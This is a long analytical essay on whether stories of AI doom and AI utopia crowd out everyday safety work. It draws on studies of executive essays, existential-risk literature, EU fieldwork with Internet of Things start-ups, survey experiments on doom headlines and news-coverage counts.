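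Another move is to admit a risk and quickly return to the benefits. Altman concedes that the story won't be "entirely positive", then says in the same sentence that the upside is tremendous. Finally, the companies are rarely mentioned, though the promised future depends on what they sell. Barkett counts only two mentions of Anthropic in Amodei's essay of about ten thousand words.

The quick return to the benefits could plausibly crowd out safety work, since a risk that the chief executive mentions only in passing gives a manager little reason to hire another tester. Barkett's reading is more convincing for Altman than for Amodei. It's hard to see what Amodei could have written to escape it, because silence about risk would look like hype and discussing risk looks like a cleverer kind of hype. Barkett does offer a test, which is whether a caveat narrows the claims that follow it, and he thinks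 Amodei's caveats fail. But the five limits arguably pass, since Amodei bases his forecast on a tenfold speed-up while saying he can imagine a much larger one.

Two essays are also a very small sample. If only half of all such essays by AI executives contained these moves, two picked at random would still both contain them a quarter of the time. Barkett chose the fullest statements he could find from the two companies rather than picking at random. He argues that the moves come partly from the companies' position, because two rivals would otherwise try to sound different. Testing this would require essays by optimists who don't run AI companies. If those contained the same moves, the companies' position would explain very little. Barkett acknowledges that he has no contrasting case. Oldenburg and Papyshev have only one text for each camp, and they call their study a snapshot.

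### The assumptions behind existential-risk arguments

A larger sample comes from *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the academic literature on existential risk from AI. The three researchers searched two databases of scholarly publications in September 2024 and got 233 results. Removing duplicates and off-topic papers left 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of the researchers.

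Many of the papers measure AI against humans, as if they were rivals. Quite a few bring in consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine would acquire it. Numerical forecasts are very common, and one author argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make speculation look like measurement. They were most struck that hardly any paper discusses the chips, money, companies and politics that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues also offer a checklist of questions for readers, such as whether an author shifts from today's AI to a hypothetical general intelligence without saying so, and whether the author gains from the alarm.

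MIRI wrote its text before this review appeared, but the text answers some of the criticism. MIRI argues that a system can pursue a goal without feelings or human-like desires, as the chess program Stockfish already does, so the danger it describes doesn't depend on machine consciousness. MIRI also takes some account of chips and companies, since its off switch would work only if advanced AI needed hardware that governments could trace. The complaint about numbers does apply to MIRI, because its figure of over 90% is a judgement with no calculation behind it.

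Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend learning from harms that people can observe. Believers in the risk also object that no one can learn from a catastrophe that ends everything. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that regulators can treat extreme scenarios as hypotheses, and that American nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island. They admit that people survived those accidents, and they leave open whether AI will be similar.

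If smaller AI failures give warning of dangerous ones, then fault reports, monitoring and incident records are among the best preparations for a catastrophe, and someone who believes the doom story should want more of them. If the first large failure comes without warning, routine work protects people from ordinary harm but does little to prevent extinction. There would then be much more reason for everyday safety work and work on extinction risk to compete for the same people.

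Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, but the search for their review left those out, so their findings describe journal papers better than they describe the doom story at large. Some of their political claims are also shaky. They write that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, yet Andreessen's manifesto names "existential risk" as part of a campaign against technology. They also state that resources spent on one future "inevitably" come from another future or a present problem. This assumes that total resources are fixed, which a study of crowding out would have to establish.

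### People who tell neither story, or both

Critics of AI's present harms reject the premise that the distant future should set the agenda, so their position isn't a midpoint between doom and promise. DAIR wants research to start from what communities need. It wants people from those communities to help frame the problem and be paid for their time, and it wants researchers to be free to refuse to build a harmful system.

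Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, connects the third camp's argument to engineering. He cites the Chevrolet Corvair, an American car whose design outpaced its safety and led to changes in how companies build cars. He complains that today's software companies leave users to find out whether a product is safe enough. He partly blames talk of superhuman AI, which he says makes people trust fragile systems and lets companies present their own design choices as the machine's behaviour. Salvaggio also called the evidence for a path to general intelligence "flimsy". That judgement looks much weaker a year later, now that models are far more capable. His point about design still holds, because a capable product can also have a dangerous fault.

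This camp's concerns don't always match those of everyday safety work. A company can consult communities carefully and still keep poor logs. DAIR asks who should decide and whether to build at all, and those questions come before most of the tasks on a product team's list.

Many prominent people tell both the doom story and the promise story. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and all three have forecast enormous benefits from AI. Amodei thinks most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks. Organisations can also combine concerns. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the British government's AI Security Institute as working on loss of control alongside misuse and bias.

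The public argument after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 also did not split along the lines of the two camps. Evan Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon, works for the company whose chief executive foresees doubled lifespans. Gary Marcus, who disputed Hubinger's forecast, does not believe the promise story.

A survey suggests that few AI researchers consider existential risk their biggest worry about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the results. A team at University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of them, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

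Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI and 1.0% human disempowerment. Adding these related worries to existential risk brings the total to 10.4%, or less if some answers fell into two categories. The larger problem is that the answers show only what people thought to name as their greatest worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance but sees misinformation every day might well write "misinformation". Karanam's headline answer, that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat, therefore goes beyond the data.

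Few researchers name extinction as their own main fear, so if doom stories pull them off routine work, they probably do so mostly by influencing the managers and funders who decide what researchers work on.

### How the two stories help each other

Both stories depend on AI becoming immensely powerful, so evidence for that premise supports both. Extinction warnings can serve as advertising, as Serazio argued, and the promise story explains why people who fear AI might go on building it. If AI could cure most diseases, stopping its development would leave many people to die of them, and if it could also kill everyone, a company that considers itself careful has a reason to build it first. A manager who accepts both arguments may feel that nothing matters as much as the next model, and routine work on the current one can easily seem unimportant by comparison.

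Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, treats alarm and utopia as two tones of the same speculative talk. He claims that corporate-leaning institutes that study AI's dangers help the industry spread this talk. He may be right about the effect in some cases, but as an account of motives, his claim doesn't fit MIRI. MIRI wants governments to halt the industry's most important projects, and it suggests that companies' work on controlling superintelligence often serves as a "fig leaf" against regulation. Salvaggio, who criticizes the doom story, also found the people in the AI risk community sincere.

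The stories differ in how much room they leave for routine safety work. MIRI's off switch and Amodei's concern with risk each give someone a reason to fund it, even if neither author has bug reports in mind. Andreessen is openly hostile to it. He lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign "against technology and against life". Trust and safety is what many internet companies call the department that handles reports of abuse. He also blames excessive caution for stopping the spread of nuclear power, which he considers perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He would see the American effort to contain nuclear technology as part of that mistake.

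Andreessen would leave much of the job to "market discipline", in which sellers improve or go out of business when buyers stay away. That can work for faults that buyers notice, such as a phone that overheats. It would have done little for the Black patients whose needs a health-care model underestimated, because the patients were not its buyers.

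## What the Internet of Things fieldwork found

The claim that talk of peril and promise gets in the way of responsible design comes from VIRT-EU, a research project that the European Union funded for three years from January 2017. Its researchers wanted to know how people who build connected devices deal with ethics in their daily work. Four of them wrote *Peril v. Promise*, a short paper for a workshop in Glasgow in May 2019.

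Ustek-Spilda and colleagues describe technology reporting about the Internet of Things as split between a future in which constant connection becomes a menace and one in which all devices communicate with each other and life runs smoothly. They also argue that because nobody can predict how the devices will develop, people assume it's impossible to identify all the ethical problems in advance. Academic discussion has therefore settled on security and privacy, which look like technical faults with technical fixes. Questions of fairness are grouped into a vague category called "social ethics", and developers' working conditions get little attention.

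That narrowing starts from uncertainty about the technology, so it could have happened even if journalists had never described either future. The evidence about journalism is also thin. To support their description of it, the four researchers cite Ustek-Spilda's *Do-ers v. Postpon-ers* (2019), a blog post about why some developers put off ethical decisions. The post doesn't analyze news coverage.

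In an earlier project report, *Public communication of in-depth research*, Powell, Ustek-Spilda and Lehuede (2018) go a little further. They mention "a brief look" at recent technology news, with the television series *Black Mirror* at one extreme and a fridge that talks to the kettle at the other. They then ask how this picture of the future influences what people build today, which is the right question. But they answer it with a framework for studying developers' ethics and don't report any effect of the coverage.

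### Three hopes about who will solve the problem

Developers told Ustek-Spilda and colleagues about three hopes for how the IoT's ethical problems would be solved. The researchers call these hopes "ethical imaginaries" and match them to Robin Mansell's models of how digital technology spreads.

Some developers said the IoT was risky because it was still new, and that engineers would have fixes for its privacy and security problems once it matured. This view puts decisions off until a later version. For example, a developer who expects next year's chip to handle encryption properly has a reason to sell this year's device without it. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues object that technology never stops causing unexpected problems, and that some harms, such as environmental damage, happen while the technology is still developing.

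Other developers wanted more regulation because they thought companies would not restrain themselves unless they had to. This leaves the decision to legislators, but these developers also admitted that the law would always lag behind the technology, so nobody is in charge of a device released before the rules are in place.

The remaining hope was that conscious consumers and developers would push for ethical products through manifestos, open-source hardware and certification marks. But subcontractors and new start-ups had little power to challenge the businesses they depended on, so many developers quickly looked to consumers instead. They reasoned that if buyers refused badly designed products, companies could no longer keep selling unfinished "beta" versions until something went seriously wrong. This leaves the decision to people who usually can't tell what a device does with their data.

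Companies that postpone ethical decisions often make them by default. Ustek-Spilda gives the example of buying sensors. A company can choose sensors from countries with strict or weak privacy and security rules, and it can pay more for rechargeable batteries or less for ones that need replacing. If it leaves the ethics for later, it has still chosen a sensor, and changing it is expensive once the product is in people's homes.

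Waiting for others to act is sometimes reasonable. A small firm that pays for more secure parts may lose customers to a cheaper rival, and a law that binds both firms removes that disadvantage. Developers said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law that took effect in May 2018, had made companies give privacy more attention. Leaving the problem to a regulator probably led companies to do more routine work on privacy than they would have done by themselves.

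In a longer version of the workshop paper, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues come closest to saying that stories affect behaviour. They point out that all three hopes depend on change from outside the industry, and argue that constant talk about the future tends to postpone what is happening now and push it onto others. But only the hope that technology will sort itself out resembles the promise story, and none of the three resembles the doom story, since a developer can want a stricter law or better-informed customers without expecting catastrophe or abundance.

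### Start-ups in five cities

The fuller study, *Engaging with ethics in Internet of Things* (Ustek-Spilda, Powell and Nemorin, 2019), draws on more than 100 field visits with start-ups in London, Barcelona, Geneva, Copenhagen and Belgrade between 2016 and 2018. The researchers went to meetups and product showcases, interviewed developers, ran design workshops and followed an accelerator, a programme that helps new companies grow. They chose small companies partly because these have few staff and little legal help, and because most start-ups are generally expected to fail within two years of launch.

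The three researchers sorted what they saw into "action positions": the Disengaged, the Pragmatist and the Idealist. A position describes how someone acts in a particular setting, not their personality. Some developers, for example, held a steady job at a conventional company but argued for a different kind of technology at meetups and online.

A co-founder of a company that put sensors into sportswear took the Disengaged position. She said she was interested in ethics, but investors were not and wanted to see "actual products". Her company was trying to raise enough money to survive until its next round of investment. Other developers in this position defended releasing products before fully testing them, saying a later version would be better.

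Because that defence concerns testing, it is the study's clearest link between optimism about the future and everyday safety work. But it may be an excuse for shipping early rather than the cause. A founder who is about to run out of money will probably ship early whatever she believes about future versions, and promising to fix problems in the next release sounds better than admitting she can't afford to wait.

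Pragmatists took up ethics when it helped the business. John, the chief executive of a start-up that the researchers call Company X, sold poor rural communities solar-powered batteries for charging their phones. The company's website promised "Power for All" and cited the United Nations' development goals. John said he wanted to make money by meeting a need that other companies had missed, and that helping poor people was a by-product. Other companies removed the link between their data and individual customers to comply with the GDPR. One developer said this spared them from having to "do ethics", though it may also have protected their customers.

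Idealists wanted to change the industry. Marcus, who had worked in technology and design for over 20 years, proposed breaking up centralised networks so that citizens could control their own data. He connected the idea to growing up beside the Franco-German border, which he could cross so easily that it seemed artificial. Another developer, who had made a wearable device for people with speech difficulties, didn't want the entertainment industry to use it, even though that could have made her money. The owner of a design studio in Amsterdam refused when clients asked him to add facial recognition to his products.

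The study doesn't report how many developers held each position, so we can't tell whether Idealists were common or rare. But developers in all three positions presumably saw similar news about the IoT. If that coverage caused disengagement, it's hard to see why it didn't affect the Idealists the same way. Funding is a better explanation, because the Disengaged position was especially common among developers who had taken money from venture capitalists or other private investors. The causation could also run the other way, if founders who care less about ethics are more willing to take such money.

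Ustek-Spilda and colleagues also looked at ten years of records from the IoT London meetup group. Only one of nearly 90 meetings was about ethics, while meetings about complying with the GDPR were much more common. The count shows that developers rarely met to discuss ethics by name, but it is weaker evidence about everyday safety work, since a meeting about data protection law could teach an engineer to encrypt customer records or delete old ones.

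A conversation at a London product showcase in April 2018 shows how much such a count can miss. *Addressing ethical gaps in 'Technology for Good'* (Powell, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues, 2022) describes a man from a logistics company who thought he had little to say about ethics because his firm complied with the GDPR. The conversation revealed that the company encrypted its clients' data and gave clients full control over it. He saw these measures as an advantage over competitors such as Google.

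### How the Trust Mark became a checklist

The Open IoT Trust Mark was meant to give conscious consumers a label to look for, much as Fairtrade does for food. Alexandra Deschamps-Sonsino and Usman Haque started the project, which revived a 2012 attempt to define an open Internet of Things. designswarm's *What does it take to make better connected products?* (2017), a founder's account, gives the motive as "fear, uncertainty and doubt". Backers feared that crowdfunded products would never arrive, and people doubted the security of devices already in their homes.

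About 60 people met at London Zoo in June 2017, and working groups later produced a list of 30 principles. One would have encouraged companies to say how long they expected a product to last and how long they would support it. Another would have let customers switch to a different digital provider if a company started to treat them badly.

In *Reflections on June 2017 IOTMark event* (2017), a participant recalls that the first discussions covered inclusion, side effects on people who never buy a connected device, and whether some products should have no connection at all, such as toys that gather data for advertising to children. The Mark had to cover everything from hairbrushes to pacemakers, and the participant concluded that no fixed set of requirements could do that. The group instead proposed loose requirements that companies would declare they met, with public documents as evidence.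 Under its working document, #iotmark, members of the public could have reported misuse.

Over the next two years, the VIRT-EU researchers attended five workshops on the Mark. Software developers, mostly white male engineers, outnumbered everyone else and were the most vocal. They argued that businesses would ignore any principles that did not put business concerns first. They supported requirements on security but resisted principles that could have undermined existing business practices. They also voted for specific actions that could be "ticked off", rather than questions that would make a team think harder about its product. In the end, eight principles from the GDPR replaced the Mark's entire section on privacy.

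The project became Better IoT, a free tool that start-ups can use to assess themselves. Its principles cover privacy, security, openness, permissions, data governance, transparency, product life cycles and whether devices work together. They do not cover inclusion or whether a product needs a connection at all. A similar scheme added a review by outside experts to the companies' self-assessment, but according to ThingsCon's *Trustable Technology* page, its prototype has ended and no longer accepts applications.

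Ustek-Spilda and colleagues treat the change as a defeat for ethics, which it partly was. But the founder had wanted a checklist from the start, because small companies were short of cash and needed help with decisions. Many items on such a list are also everyday safety work. A three-person company that checks its passwords, documents the data it collects and keeps supplying updates has made its product safer, even if nobody there has discussed values in depth.

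What the list leaves out is lost, much as the meaning of "safety" can narrow inside a company. None of the accounts traces this narrowing to a story about doom or promise. They describe commercial worries, the engineers' preference for requirements they could implement, and the difficulty of writing one standard for very different products. Fear for a young industry's reputation, rather than for humanity, did help to start the Mark.

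Better IoT lists the researchers, Ustek-Spilda, Powell and Nemorin, among its contributors, so they were not neutral observers. Their involvement gave them unusually good access, but it may also have made them more disappointed than an outsider would have been when the principles they cared about disappeared.

### Money, time and the fear of failing

Developers mostly explained their neglect of ethics by talking about running a company. The founder of a wearable technology start-up told Ustek-Spilda that "ethics never makes it into my ever-growing to-do list". Another developer relied on Google to keep his company's data secure because Google had the time and money he lacked. A chief executive felt responsible for the company's survival and for his employees' mortgages, rent and childcare.

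Larger companies have the same conflict between departments. A designer at a trade show told Powell and colleagues that brand and marketing managers "interrupted" attempts to design ethically, because they wanted more customer data and more time spent on their apps. The designer had the relevant values and skills but did not make the final decisions.

Such explanations don't prove a cause. It's easier to blame an investor than to admit not caring, and people may not notice how news coverage has influenced them. The researchers' questions also affected the answers. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that they often began by asking about ethics, which made ethics seem urgent and like something developers ought to have encountered. They also admit that the 2019 study did not explore how the limits on developers' choices arose.

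The fieldwork therefore neither shows nor rules out an effect of doom-or-utopia stories on developers' work. Showing one would take evidence that particular developers had come across such stories and then put off a test or repair they would otherwise have done. For example, the researchers could have compared start-ups before and after a burst of alarming coverage, or asked developers what they had read before they made a decision.

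Investors could be an indirect link, since a company that raises money on a promise can then face a deadline to deliver it. The sportswear founder's situation fits this explanation, but the study doesn't trace her investors' demands to anything they had read or heard, and investors also want a return from companies with modest plans.

The theory behind the fieldwork limits what the interviews can prove about institutions. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues take the idea of an imaginary from Charles Taylor by way of Mansell. The workshop paper doesn't cite Jasanoff and Kim, and the fuller study cites Jasanoff only once, for an article about data. The researchers were looking for unspoken assumptions rather than institutional backing, so their interviews are poorly suited to testing claims about sociotechnical imaginaries.

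### Manifestos that used alarm to demand action

Fritsch, Shklovski and Douglas-Jones, also of VIRT-EU, analysed 28 European documents from 2010 to 2017 in which IoT designers and developers called for change in their industry (*Calling for a Revolution*, 2018). Only seven were labelled manifestos, but the others shared features of the genre, such as a description of a crisis or instructions to designers for dealing with it.

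Many of the documents are bleak. One essay puts hacked webcams and leaked customer data alongside war, climate change and the rise of far-right nationalism. Fritsch and colleagues noticed a general sense of impending apocalypse, which the documents' writers used as a reason to demand a better future.

Writers often asked companies for ordinary remedies, such as supplying updates for a reasonable period, making devices easier to repair, and showing users when a sensor was collecting data. Most placed responsibility on designers and developers in their daily work, and none explicitly called for political or legal change. This is a surprising contrast with the interviews, in which many developers looked to regulators or consumers. The documents combined alarm with a demand for more everyday safety work.

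The writers were harsher about the promise story. In one manifesto, designers pledged not to believe the hype and to be "skeptical of the cult of the new". Fritsch and colleagues interpret hype as clouding people's judgement and leaving too little time for reflection. This would be a form of crowding out, but the documents only show that critics of hype believed it was happening.

Writing a manifesto is also different from testing a device. People who write manifestos probably cared about responsible technology beforehand, so their alarm may result from their values rather than cause them. Still, the documents make it hard to argue that talk of peril always leads developers to postpone decisions or pass them to someone else.

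A little outside evidence suggests that stories can help. Simply Secure's *Professional Knowledge and IoT* reports on discussions with about 30 developers at a festival in London in October 2016. Developers who already took security seriously needed reliable sources of information and stories to convince their colleagues. A story about a hacked baby monitor could plausibly persuade a manager to pay for a security test because it describes a fault the team can look for, whereas a story about human extinction gives a device company much less to act on.

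### What the researchers would change

VIRT-EU's researchers think developers rely too heavily on weighing costs against benefits, especially when the benefits are measured in money. They combine three other approaches. Virtue ethics is about what a good person would do and how good conduct becomes a habit. The capability approach is about what people can do, given their money, position and other constraints. Care ethics concerns how people depend on one another, and the work of maintaining and repairing what they rely on.

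Powell and colleagues illustrate the combination of these three ethical approaches with a camera that photographs the inside of a fridge whenever someone opens the door. Its developer wanted to reduce food waste. Under virtue ethics, that aim matters, but so does whether a camera is a good way to achieve it. The capability approach explains why the company might not build something better. Sensors that detect spoiled food are complicated and might require a whole new fridge, while investors tend to want a simple product that the company can sell in large numbers. Care ethics could widen the analysis to include the owner's flatmate, who may not want a photograph taken every time he gets the milk.

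The project turned these ideas into practical tools. VIRT-EU's *D6.3 Service Package 2* (2020) lists a questionnaire about data collection, workshop formats, and the Ethical Stack, a tool for mapping a product and its team. In the Open Rights Group's hosted version, a team enters each sensor, processor and type of connection in its device. The tool then prompts the team to reconsider choices that could cause ethical problems, keeping in mind values such as autonomy, safety and accountability.

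CORDIS's *Immersive ethics tool helps developers avoid Internet of Things dystopia* describes another exercise, Bear & Co, which lets developers practise before anything goes wrong. Participants play employees of an imaginary company that makes smart teddy bears, and see how small, apparently harmless decisions can lead to serious trouble. Bear & Co is based on CloudPets, a real company whose toys recorded millions of conversations between parents and children and stored them where hackers could easily reach them.

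Irina Shklovski, who coordinated VIRT-EU, wants the toolkit to give developers the language, structure and authority to start conversations about ethics. She says in CORDIS's *The ethics of designing smart devices* that it is not "yet another checklist". Authority may be the hardest of these to supply, because a designer who can explain why a microphone is risky still needs a manager who will listen.

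In a five-person start-up, the remedy could begin with an hour's meeting on Monday, before the team orders parts. Somebody would have to explain why the device needs a microphone, who might overhear what it records, and how long the company will supply security updates. If the team drops the microphone, it also avoids having to protect the recordings. On Thursday, one developer might spend the day, a fifth of their working week, on faults users have reported instead of new features, with permission to delay the next release if a fault is serious.

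By 2022, Powell and colleagues had become more interested in who pays for that day. They argue that their earlier approach focused too much on individual virtue. At an accelerator for companies that wanted to use technology for good, they heard a speaker tell founders that they could "fake" the programme's principles if they had none of their own. Some founders had worked for two years without pay, and the programme treated this as a sign of dedication.

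Powell and colleagues now put more weight on regulation, the distribution of resources and professional norms. That emphasis fits what developers told them better than a focus on ethics training. The sportswear founder had already said she was interested in ethics. She would have had more reason to act on that interest if her investors had made their next payment depend on a security test and had given her enough time and money to fix whatever it found.

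## Whether doom stories lower concern about present harms

In June 2023, a month after the extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared extinction warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price quotes and criticises the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

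Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, and the linguist Emily Bender argue much the same in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They point to wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They say companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender repeated the argument in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* quoted her accusing AI companies of telling people to "look over here" instead of at environmental destruction and labour exploitation.

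Hanna and Bender claim that the extinction risk is imaginary and that talking about it draws attention away from present harms. Talking about it could have that effect even if the risk is real.

The belief that AI stories distract people is older than ChatGPT. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, who thought that stories of threats and miracle solutions gave the public a misleading picture of the technology. The study did not question the public, so it shows only what experts believed about them.

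### The argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn the distraction hypothesis into a formal argument, which in shortened form goes:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
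2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that extinction talk caused the investment boom, and think ChatGPT more plausibly caused both. They also note that tobacco and energy executives were prominent in policy debates while playing down their products' dangers, so executives don't need a doom story to be prominent there. Companies still react to present harms that embarrass them. In February 2024, for example, Google took an image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

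They also reject the second premise because attention and money are not always fixed, but they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias might want to clean a model's training data, while someone worried about a superhuman system's goals might think doing so would achieve nothing.

Swoboda and colleagues fairly conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported". But a lack of evidence for an effect doesn't show that the effect is absent, and critics such as Hanna and Bender would need only one of the four effects to be real and harmful. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. That interest is relevant, although readers can check the argument without relying on him.

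### Price's reply to Nature

Price bases his reply on the risk-management rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause, so it can be large even when the probability is small.

Price's example is the Space Shuttle Challenger. In 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 in 100,000 launches, but engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could end humanity, he suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about 1 in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit. Even that isn't especially strict, because with eight billion people at risk, it would still mean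 an expected loss of 800 lives, compared with 0.07 for a shuttle launch at the engineers' estimate.

One objection is that the rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price replies that experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe far above tiny. This answers the objection only if the experts' estimates deserve some trust, which Bareis and colleagues doubt.

Price gives a good reason not to dismiss extinction risk, but even a risk that deserves attention can draw it away from other problems. He argues that governments should deal with short-term and long-term risks together, partly because decisions about today's AI may limit later choices. He also admits that time and money are finite. Researchers have to measure whether people actually become less concerned about present harms.

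### What happened when people read doom headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to fit a hypothesis to the results. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

Each study had four groups. Three read five headlines each, with their opening lines. One of these groups read about AI as an existential threat, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

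Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix different judgements, so in Study 2 they asked instead how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three measures.

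The doom headlines raised concern about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause such outcomes rose by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, with adjusted p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would probably look true by luck. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

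| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, although only the one from Study 1 is clearly distinguishable from zero. If doom headlines strongly reduced concern about present harms, most of the estimates should be negative.

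The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is awkward because the distraction hypothesis predicts it and its adjusted p-value is only just above the usual cutoff. A person who has just read about human extinction may think losing a job would matter less, even if job loss now seems more likely.

Study 3 did not reproduce the fall seen in Study 2. Its published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on impact, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42 but does not rule out a smaller one. Study 2's result may have been a fluke. But Study 3 had no British participants, and its participants rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one from each category. Either difference could have affected the result, so it would be useful to repeat Study 2 in both countries.

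The impact question may also be a poor measure. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and of benefits. Anyone who took extinction literally should have rated its impact much higher. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people worry much more about present risks. That fits the participants' ratings of capability and likelihood but not of impact.

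Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but they tested the distraction hypothesis only with ratings. Someone can rate their concern about deepfakes nine out of ten and never contact a legislator about them. The experiments provide good evidence against a large, immediate effect on reported concern, but much weaker evidence about effects on behavior.

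### Months of alarm

Five headlines take a minute or two to read, but people who follow the news have heard warnings about AI for years. Longer exposure can change minds more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard that raised the audience's median estimate of the existential risk posed by unimpeded AI development from 50% to 70%. People who attend such an event are hardly typical, but asking them about fraud and bias before and after it would test the distraction hypothesis with much stronger exposure than five headlines.

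Psychologists call the idea behind the hypothesis a "finite pool of worry", in which anxiety about one threat leaves less for others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts this with the idea that worry spreads from one danger to the next, and describes the evidence as mixed.

The pandemic let researchers test whether months of alarming news about one threat lower concern about another. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. Without the pandemic, however, concern might have risen. The public also knew climate change well by 2019, so worries about less familiar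 problems such as biased software may be easier to displace. But extinction and bias are both AI risks, so alarm about one could easily make people suspicious of the whole technology.

### Journalists and politicians

Doom stories could also crowd out present harms without changing readers' minds, if editors and politicians stopped discussing those harms to make room. The available counts suggest that present harms still get most of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analyses 16,312 news articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them, societal risks such as job losses and political deception in 50.6%, and legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination in 32.9%.

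OpenAI's GPT-4o did most of the sorting, and in a check of 1,060 summaries it put about 15% in a clearly wrong category. The gap between 7% and 51% is probably too large for such errors to explain. But the count doesn't account for how many people read each article, and the articles date from before the September 2026 wave of publicity about extinction.

A smaller Swedish study covers the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 newspaper opinion pieces published up to October 2023. Thirty-one were mainly about short-term risks and 11 about long-term ones. Pieces on both kinds of risk became more common after the release, but those on short-term risks increased more. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74, none of them about long-term risk. The sample is small, and ChatGPT probably drove both increases, so the study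 doesn't show how many pieces on present harms Swedish newspapers would have printed without the extinction debate.

### Searches and grants after the 2023 surge

Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a late-2023 check by Grunewald, who looked for signs that policy, public interest and money had moved away from present harms after extinction warnings surged that spring. Grunewald works on AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side of the debate.

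Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the surge than before it, but interest in AI as a whole had also grown. Grunewald tried to separate the two effects statistically. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies) in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and with falls of 0.3 in searches for "copyright" and 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics". For most topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The method assumes that nothing except general interest in AI drove both kinds of search. Grunewald admits this is false and calls the evidence weak.

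The grants show a similar pattern. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. DAIR received $1.1 million over two years, up from an earlier $1 million over three. So extinction talk did not stop either group from raising money. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and nobody knows whether these grants would have been larger without the surge in such talk.

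The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is better evidence for distraction from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues argue that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, much as a climate summit spends little time on local air pollution. This is plausible, although present harms can also be international, as when companies sell biased hiring software across borders.

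### New laws on catastrophic risk

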